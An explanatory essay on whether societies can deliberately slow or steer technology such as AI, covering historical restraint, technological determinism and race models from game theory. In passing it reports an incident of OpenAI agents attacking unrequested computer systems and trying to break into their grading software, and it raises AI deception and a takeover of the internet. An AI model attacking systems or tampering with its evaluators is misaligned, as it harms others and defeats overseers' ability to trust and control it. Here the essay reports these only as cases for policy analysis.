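# Can a technological civilisation choose to slow or steer its own development before the risks become irreversible?

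## What does it mean to slow or steer technology?

A society's technological capabilities, for good or harm, tend to grow over time. Slowing technology means reducing the speed of this growth, while steering it means changing which capabilities arrive, and in what order, with or without slowing the growth. People have slowed and steered particular technologies for centuries, often without meaning to. Since 1945, some scientists, philosophers and governments have called for more deliberate efforts, arguing that a few technologies could do irreparable damage.

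### Kinds of slowing and steering

A technology's pace and direction can change separately. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) recounts that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, until buyers turned to combustion engines, which seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. The car industry changed direction without slowing down. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has suggested that the most advanced AI projects might agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models, an idea that the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes with approval. This would be closer to a pure limit on pace, because it would apply whatever the models were for.

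Limits on development also differ from limits on deployment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, proposed a limit on development. It wanted AI companies to pause the training of more powerful systems, but did not object to people using the systems already on the market (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, 2023). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a limit on deployment in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). A government could block the release of a model that failed safety tests, much as aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft. But the blocked model would still exist, and a thief can copy it or its owners can change their minds. A deployment rule also doesn't prevent harm that occurs before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry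 out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the software that was grading them.

Delaying a technology is also different from giving it up. Late in 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model, from November to January, according to an essay by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, by contrast, all abandoned "death dust", a weapon meant to scatter radioactive material, and have not gone back to it. Some proposals fall in between. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Such a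 ban would have no set end date, and it would be permanent if those conditions were never met.

Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and attractive to someone, whether for a month or permanently. Maas uses the word only for indefinite restraint. Delays that nobody intended don't count. English investors, for example, avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Such cases are good evidence that the timing of a technology isn't fixed, but poor evidence that a society can set it on purpose.

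### Irreversible risk

An irreversible risk is a chance of an outcome that no later choice can repair, such as human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a bad political order that nobody can dislodge. The idea owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. He classed a car theft, for example, as personal and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. He used the term "existential risks" for dangers that are both global and terminal, meaning that intelligent life from Earth would die out or permanently lose most of its potential. A conventional world war would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from both.

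Societies have mostly learned to manage dangerous technology through accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and the next aircraft is safer. Humanity survived even Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical disaster, and could learn from them. This method fails when the first large accident could leave nobody able to learn from it. Bostrom concluded that people would have to act on foresight in such cases and bear the costs before anything had gone wrong. They would have to rely on institutions and instincts that developed in response to other kinds of danger. They would also have only a weak incentive to pay for reducing existential risk, since everyone benefits whether or not they contribute.

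The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a decision of this kind. Before the first test, in 1945, Edward Teller had calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not test this without risking the catastrophe itself. According to the computer scientist Bill Joy in Wired (2000), a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people can only decide based on what they know at the time.

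Stopping technological development can also be irreversible, which complicates the case for caution. By Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential disaster if it gave up technological development for good, even if everyone lived in comfort, because it would lose most of what it might have become. Someone who rejects that judgement could still worry about how a stop might become permanent. Bostrom observed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that, in the past, a country whose policies stopped growth fell behind others, which could then invade it or force it to reform. A single world authority would have no outside competitor to correct it. A short delay therefore carries quite different risks from a permanent global ban, and an argument for one does not carry over to the other.

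### How the question arose

Governments took up the problem in 1946. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its technical expert, proposed that an international authority should own and run the atomic activities that could lead to a bomb. The plan would have steered atomic development much more than stopped it. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, praised it in his covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) for controlling only the dangerous activities and leaving other research as free as possible. Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations that June in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), adding punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted instead to outlaw the weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position in the following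 six months. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Joy revived the idea in 2000, with the 1946 plans in mind, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought that defensive shields against these technologies would come too late or prove as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic alternative Joy saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy acknowledged that this would be harder than in 1946, because nuclear weapons came out of government laboratories and needed uranium or plutonium, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and anyone can copy an idea. Two years later Bostrom, starting from much the same facts, concluded instead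 that a ban on a lucrative technology would not hold everywhere in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and that with a self-replicating machine one violation might be enough to cause a disaster. Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order, so they should try to get the defences before the weapons, an approach Bostrom called differential technological development.

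In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, but the laboratories carried on. In September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of those laboratories, called for "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability arrives, without necessarily halting the work.

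### Some AI vocabulary

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Compute is the processing power developers use to train, run and experiment on models. For over a decade, more compute has brought greater general ability, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. This is one reason proposals to slow AI so often target compute. Another is that chips are physical objects, which inspectors can count. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue what people intend. A model can be extremely capable and badly aligned, and this combination most worries people who want to slow down.

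Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which in turn builds the next generation. Development could speed up because each generation might shorten the wait for the one after it. Amodei dates a sharp acceleration of this kind to the summer of 2026 and fears that, left unchecked, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. One common marker of where this might lead is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

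By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents were completing, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day.

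### Four conditions

A civilisation can slow or steer its technology before the risks become irreversible only if four conditions all hold: the path of technology is not fixed in advance, the parties who matter can hold back together, they see the danger in time, and the time they gain by holding back lowers the risk.

Meeting all four conditions is hard. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. In reality the conditions affect one another, sometimes helping and sometimes hindering. Agreement is easier when everybody can see the danger, but waiting until then uses up the time that the agreement was supposed to provide.

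The best-known claim about whether technology's path is fixed is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain all the important capabilities that it is possible to obtain. Even if that is right, it leaves open when and in what order those capabilities arrive, which is what matters for many dangers. Maas lists dozens of technologies that someone delayed or dropped, including Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Cost, bureaucratic infighting or a belief that the technology would never work explains many of these cases. The cases most relevant to deliberate choice are those in which worry about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have decided the matter, and Maas finds only a few of them.

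Who has to hold back depends on the technology. Only a superpower could have built Teller's bomb, and only a few companies can pay for the compute behind a frontier model. The self-replicating nanomachines that worried Bostrom would need neither rare materials nor a large factory, so almost anybody might have to hold back. Restraint is easier when few parties are involved, but they still need to trust each other. Baruch told the United Nations that before a country gives up a winning weapon "it must have more than words to reassure it", and AI companies are in a similar position. In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei put the gap between leading American developers at rarely more than a few months, and their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve. A company that stopped alone for a year could therefore expect to be behind its competitors when it resumed.

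The effects of a technology are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem Amodei cites as the Collingridge dilemma. Society can still respond late to ordinary harms, though at greater expense. For irreversible harms, Bostrom warned that we cannot wait for a visible demonstration, "because it might itself be the end". A small accident can serve as a warning if people choose to treat it as one. Amodei sees the attack by OpenAI's agents this way. It hurt nobody and cost little, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the entire internet. He also concedes that the episode is easy to dismiss as one company's failure.

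Amodei says the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could explain what to do with the extra months. He argues that the models of that year were too weak to deceive or scheme much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now have more capable models to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But the Future of Life Institute had proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules and set up independent audits. Writing such rules does not obviously require a dangerous model to study. Amodei also runs one of the companies that the 2023 letter asked to stop, so his view of its timing is convenient for him, though that does not make it wrong. The disagreement is about whether the most important safety work can be done before dangerous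 systems exist.

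## Is technological development inevitable?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. Several scholars held similar views between the 1960s and the 1980s. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about and found people arguing, guessing and running into dead ends. In 2025, Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the two camps had mostly been studying technology at different scales. Historians see decisions when they look closely, but over centuries they see trends that nobody decided on, such as the steady rise in the speed of transport.

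Determinists also disagree about how much is fixed. Some think only that humanity will eventually acquire certain powers, while others think the order and manner in which it acquires them are fixed too. Only the stronger view would make trying to slow or steer development pointless.

### Several inventors at once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert K. Merton, another sociologist, later argued that this is the normal pattern, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, extend the argument to AI. They point out that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting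 aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that no single inventor can hold a technology back. Suppose ten teams are pursuing an invention and each has a 20% chance of succeeding in any given year. The average wait is about 1.1 years. If one team gives up, the wait rises to about 1.2 years, so its decision makes almost no difference. If nine give up, the wait rises to five years, and if all ten do, the invention doesn't arrive. Simultaneous discovery is therefore much weaker evidence about what a whole society can hold back, especially since nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult.

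A list of multiple discoveries also contains only things that somebody discovered. To know whether inventions usually appear soon after they become possible, we would need to count the ones that were possible but didn't appear, and nobody has a complete list of those. Some inventions certainly came late. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that sped up the work, appeared in 1733.

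Barnett and his co-founders also point to civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities on a grid, the number zero and tax collectors. Barnett and his co-founders include the wheel among the inventions on which separate civilisations converged. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Luke Drago objects that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. A common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. Whatever the reason, a society can know of an invention for centuries without putting it to its most obvious use.

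### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful claim. It holds that, unless research and development more or less stop, humanity will sooner or later gain every important "basic capability" that some possible technology could provide. Basic capabilities here are broad powers such as flight, as opposed to particular machines.

The argument for inevitability is that funding decisions affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. Even if every government and company ignored a capability, scientific instruments and general understanding would keep improving. The neglected route would get easier until a tiny effort was enough, or someone would reach the same capability by another route.

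Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a capability that is within their reach, even though research in general continues. A permanent and successful ban on a single technology would be an example of the second.

The conjecture contains no dates, so any finite delay is compatible with it. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but it took until 1991 for most of it to exist as a working machine. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, counts this delay of more than a century and a half as an example of the conjecture coming true, even though he thinks machinists of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts. Drago complains that the Mechanize argument is unfalsifiable, and the same complaint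 applies here, because a believer can always say that a missing capability will arrive later. The conjecture gives some reason to doubt that a ban on one technology could last forever while the science around it advances, but it doesn't help us judge whether the ban could last fifty years.

Bostrom also points out that a civilisation can obtain a capability without using it. Sandberg goes further, arguing that if some possible technologies could end the world, and humanity will otherwise obtain all of them, people have good reason to coordinate to make the conjecture false. In a related objection to the Mechanize essay, Jan Kulveit argues that humanity is not very good at acting as a single agent today but could improve, and that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose its path. If so, whether technological development is inevitable depends partly on political conditions,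 which can change.

### How competition selects technologies

Simultaneous discovery explains why inventions appear, but not why societies that dislike them end up using them. In his doctoral work, a 2015 paper and an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe proposed that military–economic competition forces them to. He argued that a society can decline a new technology, but if another society adopts it and becomes richer or stronger as a result, the first must adopt it too or gradually lose territory, trade and people to societies that have.

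His main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and over roughly two centuries Japan largely lost the technology. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return in a year with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

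Japan's choice lasted about 200 years, far longer than anyone now proposes to delay AI, though determinists can fairly say that it eventually ended. Japan also had advantages that few countries can count on, since it was an island nation, hard to invade, and its potential enemies were far away for most of that time. Military competition forces countries to adopt a technology quickly only when rivals are in close contact and the technology gives a large advantage. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, but he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments.

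Competition rewards whatever helps a society gain and keep resources, whether or not it is good for the people in it. Dafoe notes that farming probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. He also describes a slower kind of selection, in addition to the military and economic kinds, in which a society can beat its rivals and still fail because it ruins its environment. If a technology brings an advantage within a year and an irreversible catastrophe within twenty, competition will favour adopting it, and the slower selection may come too late to help anyone. But if every society able to build a technology held back, none would be under pressure from the others to build it.

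### Is the course of AI already set?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil combine these arguments into a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and manner, whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not change where it ends up.

Some who see technological development as inevitable accept that societies have restricted some technologies, but argue that restraint fails when a technology offers a fast and overwhelming advantage. In their view, countries could limit nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did much the same job, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so its absence after a single generation proves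 little. They think AI offers a fast and overwhelming advantage in almost every kind of work, and that AI which replaces people will outcompete AI which only assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

This is a serious argument against giving up AI for good, but a weak one against slowing it down, because Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible. They want to hasten automation because they expect it to bring cures and abundance sooner, which only makes sense if people can change when automation happens. They also have a commercial interest in being believed, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

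Drago argues that deliberate choices have already changed AI's timing. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a large donation from people who did not expect a return. It later released ChatGPT, although most of its staff did not expect the product to succeed. Drago believes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. That estimate seems too high given Dafoe's other point, that cheap computing would eventually have let any doctoral student stumble on the main ideas behind neural networks if researchers had not already found them. Researchers had those ideas long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Dafoe concludes that a breakthrough of this kind can come at any time between when hardware makes it possible and when it becomes so easy that someone is bound to find it. People's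 choices determine when in that period it happens, but nobody knows how long the period is for any particular advance.

Drago also points out that few researchers can advance AI, so their decisions about where to work matter. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2025, because AI does a growing share of the research.

### Would history repeat itself?

The opposite view is that technology is path-dependent, meaning that early and sometimes accidental events have lasting effects on what comes later. In 1989, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could rewind the history of life and run it again, it would turn out completely differently. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy asks what would happen if we did the same with the history of technology.

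Clancy's case rests partly on the number of possible inventions. Most inventions combine things that already exist, and each new one can then become a part of others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on how inventions build on one another, gives the example of the light bulb, which made possible the desk lamp, the spotlight and the headlight. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. No civilisation could try more than a tiny fraction of these. Clancy adds that inventors explore the possibilities haphazardly, and that inventions that get ahead early tend to attract more money and users and stay ahead. History never reruns on a large scale, but Clancy judges that small-scale "replays" of invention show path dependence at least large enough to notice.

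But Clancy thinks Gould's conclusion goes too far for technology. Most of those combinations are probably useless, and the useful ones may be few enough for different civilisations to find the same ones. The laws of nature are the same wherever research starts. Human inventors can also look ahead, which evolution cannot. Clancy concludes that people can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones will tend to appear in some form.

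Historians have looked for path dependence by studying alternative technologies that people actually built. Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, concludes that metal replaced wood in aircraft partly because people associated metal with progress. By the mid-1930s, designers of high-performance military aircraft had almost all moved to metal, but a few kept working on wood, using new synthetic glues. When aluminium ran short in the Second World War, all the major combatants built wooden aircraft, including the de Havilland Mosquito, one of the most successful aircraft of the war.

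However, the wooden Mosquito bomber shows only that designers had a choice about how to build military aircraft, not that anyone had a choice about whether military aircraft would exist. Much of the historians' evidence is similar: it is strongest for choice over the form a technology takes and weakest for choice over whether the basic capability is developed, which is what Bostrom's conjecture is about. Form can still make a great difference to how much harm a technology does. In 1965 Ralph Nader used existing safety research to show that manufacturers could be making far safer cars, which would have saved lives without anyone giving up driving.

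### Technologies that nobody built

The most direct evidence against inevitability would be technologies that people could have had but went without. Maas's survey of technological restraint collects about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, ranging from weather weapons to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas thinks this may be an undercount, because people forget weapons that states planned but never built, and some decisions left no public record.

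People forget failed predictions of inevitability too. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* recalls one by Phil Libin, then head of the software company Evernote. After trying Google's computerised glasses, he firmly predicted that within about three years he would find it "barbaric" to look at the world without them. The product flopped, but companies have since gone back to selling smart glasses, so the flop is better evidence that Libin got the date wrong than that the technology will fail.

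The main objection to lists like Maas's is that many of the technologies were not very good. An engineer who drops a design because it is too expensive or doesn't work is not showing restraint. The early electric car is a disputed example. Maas attributes its decline to buyers' tastes. An obvious alternative is that the batteries of the time stored too little energy, which would also explain why buyers preferred petrol cars for touring. Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that if more people had bought electric cars, more money would have gone into better batteries. Dafoe suspects that claims of path dependence are often overstated, because the winning technology usually had lower costs or greater benefits from the start. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested more moderately that early investment might have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years. That seems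 more plausible than the idea that electric cars could have been in wide use for the past century, but it is still a meaningful change in timing.

A case should therefore count as true restraint only if the technology was feasible, somebody able to build it wanted it, and it still wasn't built. Most candidates do not clearly meet all three conditions. Nuclear-powered aircraft were so costly and hazardous that air forces probably gave up little by dropping them. Human reproductive cloning is probably feasible, but Sandberg thinks the bans have held simply because so few people want it. Edward Teller wanted his enormous bomb, but he could not build it without a government that also wanted it.

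The test is hard to apply because nobody can be sure that an unbuilt machine would have worked, and once a project has ended, people tend to say that it never would have. Governments can also want a weapon to different degrees, and a treaty or public disgust can make them want it less. If a government loses interest for that reason, it would be odd to say that restraint played no part. Even a long list of cases wouldn't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. But a few cases that clearly pass the test would be enough to refute the claim that every feasible and wanted technology gets built promptly.

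Sandberg compares a range of bans and finds that they work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions and when the rewards are high. None of the bans was completely effective. Frontier AI is a mixed case because training a leading model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but a great many people want the result and no single body decides for the world. Maas adds that governments found it easier to abandon projects that would earn nothing until they were finished, whereas AI companies can sell each model along the way.

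### Timing, sequence and who gets there first

Few writers who think it is inevitable which technologies get developed also think the timing is inevitable. The defensible kind of determinism is therefore compatible with delaying development by years or decades, though people may not use that time well.

The order in which technologies appear is also at least partly open. Some technologies depend on others, as telescopes depend on clear glass. But many develop independently, and their order could easily have been different. Sandberg suggests that people could have invented vaccines before they made long ocean voyages, which would have spared the Americas terrible epidemics. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox by 1549, only a few decades after Columbus's voyages.

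Choosing a better order in advance is much harder than spotting one in hindsight. Dafoe points out that a planner would have to find two viable paths and then predict where each would lead. Even the first step is difficult, since anyone who reliably knew what was about to become possible could make a fortune.

It also matters who develops a technology first. Bell's telephone application was the fifth filing of its day at the patent office and Gray's was the thirty-ninth, and the order helped decide who got the patent, though the world would have had telephones either way. A difference of a few months might matter far more with a technology that could give its first owner lasting power, or that a careless developer could lose control of. Although Dafoe is interested in impersonal forces, he thinks a great deal depends on the character and ideas of a few people at pivotal moments. He gave this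 as a reason for leaving academia to advise the heads of DeepMind from inside the company.

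## Why do rivals build what they would all rather delay?

Two rivals can both want a technology to arrive later and still hurry to build it, because neither controls what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two main explanations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, and races only because it lacks that confidence.

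Two countries in a race could be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and the race alone doesn't show which. If they agreed to slow down, each side in a prisoner's dilemma would want to break the agreement, so somebody would have to punish cheating. In an assurance game, each side would want to keep it as long as it believed the other was keeping it too.

### One race, two games

Suppose two countries are deciding whether to race for a powerful technology. Each values winning safely at 10, both holding back at 6, losing safely at 2, and a disaster at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race that ends safely is worth 6 on average, the same as both holding back. Any risk of disaster therefore makes a mutual race worse for both countries than if both held back.

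A fairly safe technology might carry a 10% chance of disaster if one country races alone and a 30% chance if both race. If its rival holds back, a country can expect 90% of 10, or 9, from racing and 6 from holding back too. If its rival races, it can expect 70% of 6, or 4.2, from racing. Holding back would give it a 90% chance of a safe defeat worth 2, for an expected value of 1.8. Racing is better either way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 4.2 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back.

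If the chances of disaster rise to 50% and 60%, racing alone is worth only 5, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if the rival races, joining in is worth 2.4 and holding back is worth 1. This is now an assurance game with two stable outcomes. Either both countries race or both hold back, and in each case neither gains by changing course alone.

| What happens | Value to a country at 10% and 30% risk | Value to a country at 50% and 60% risk |
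|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 9 | 5 |
| Both race | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Only its rival races | 1.8 | 1 |

Only the danger has changed. If racing alone carries a probability p of disaster, its expected value is 10 × (1 − p). Once p exceeds 40%, this is less than the 6 a country gets when everyone holds back, so it is no longer tempted to race alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives the general threshold as the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a disaster, both measured relative to everyone holding back. In the example, that is 4 ÷ (4 + 6). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times it falls to 1%.

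The essay describes nine to one as a conservative ratio, since disaster could mean extinction. A reader replied that a leader who hopes advanced AI will cure ageing may see a quick win as the difference between dying and living almost forever, which would push the threshold back up. The threshold therefore depends on both the technology and what the people in charge want.

The belief that a technology is dangerous can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if both governments hold it. If one government accepts the higher risk figures and the other accepts the lower ones, the sceptical government will race whatever the other does. The worried government, if it knows this, will race as well, even if it is convinced that the race will probably kill everyone, because a payoff of 2.4 is better than 1.

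Once both sides see the danger, the remaining obstacle is doubt about whether the other will hold back. At the higher risk figures, holding back is the better choice only for a country that thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to do the same. If losing were worth 0 instead of 2, that figure would rise to 67%, so fear of the rival's victory makes restraint harder even though it doesn't affect the 40% threshold. Greater danger makes restraint easier. If racing alone carried a 70% chance of disaster and a mutual race 80%, a country would need only 17% confidence that its rival would hold back. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries don't need to trust each other if each can make the other's cheating easy enough to detect and the consequences severe enough to deter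 it.

Public statements are weak evidence of which game people think they are in. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer everyone pausing to no one pausing. An interviewer would learn more by asking whether a company would stay paused if it could secretly carry on while the others kept their word.

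### Racing to the Precipice

In the two-country example, racing is a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which teams instead choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

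A team that wins safely gets 1, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but its victory becomes a little more dangerous. In equilibrium these effects cancel out for every team, so none wants to lower its safety further. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team's safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. A high maximum makes teams safer because differences in capability then usually decide the race, and lowering safety does little to improve a team's chances.

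Suppose the maximum capability is 2. Two teams with full enmity each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (1 × 2) = 1, which means complete safety. Five such teams each choose 0.4, so the winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If the five teams halved their enmity, each would choose 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge.

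Their more surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For the same two enemy teams, the risk is zero if neither knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front.

These results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

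### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed both assumptions in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). If a lead only improves the odds of winning, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut more corners on safety. The first effect can outweigh the second. They found that a race is safer when countries know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely, and that a race is more dangerous when more of the safety depends on the loser.

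That seems more realistic, since luck plays a part in most research. But it doesn't settle whether AI developers should reveal their progress to each other, because people disagree about how decisive a small lead in AI would be. If recursive self-improvement lets a leader extend its lead quickly, the original warning about knowledge may still apply.

The rival that is behind may be the more dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states and finds that a laggard will cut corners to gamble for an advantage if the rivalry is bitter and it is fairly close to the leader. If the rivalry is milder or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Safety improvements can also help less than expected, because states may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it.

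People seem to behave similarly in such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired anonymous participants as rival companies, which could develop their technology safely or unsafely over an average of ten rounds. Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Strangers in a short game are a rough stand-in for governments, but the result is some reason to worry about an agreement that leaves one side permanently behind.

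*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of lopsided outcome in a model of two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Both pause if they both fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, they may be in an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The paper concludes that a moratorium could serve each state's own interests. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but anyone can check the assumptions on which the conclusion depends, such as a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, which is based on surveys of researchers.

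A country that develops AI carefully may still come first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, the added danger causes both the same loss. When the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than that loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. When the gain is smaller, they are in an assurance game, and each does better by holding back as long as the other does. If the first prize is worth 10, the second prize is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one, then accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Its expected gain is 2, so a loss above 2 would be enough to make restraint stable.

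Rivals usually choose more than once, which gives them another way to cooperate. Each can keep to the normal pace while the other does, and threaten to accelerate for good if the other cheats. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this works best when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and the final breakthrough seems far away. The breakthrough ends the game, so the threat weakens as it gets closer.

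In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh asked whether companies that care only about profit could slow themselves down. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

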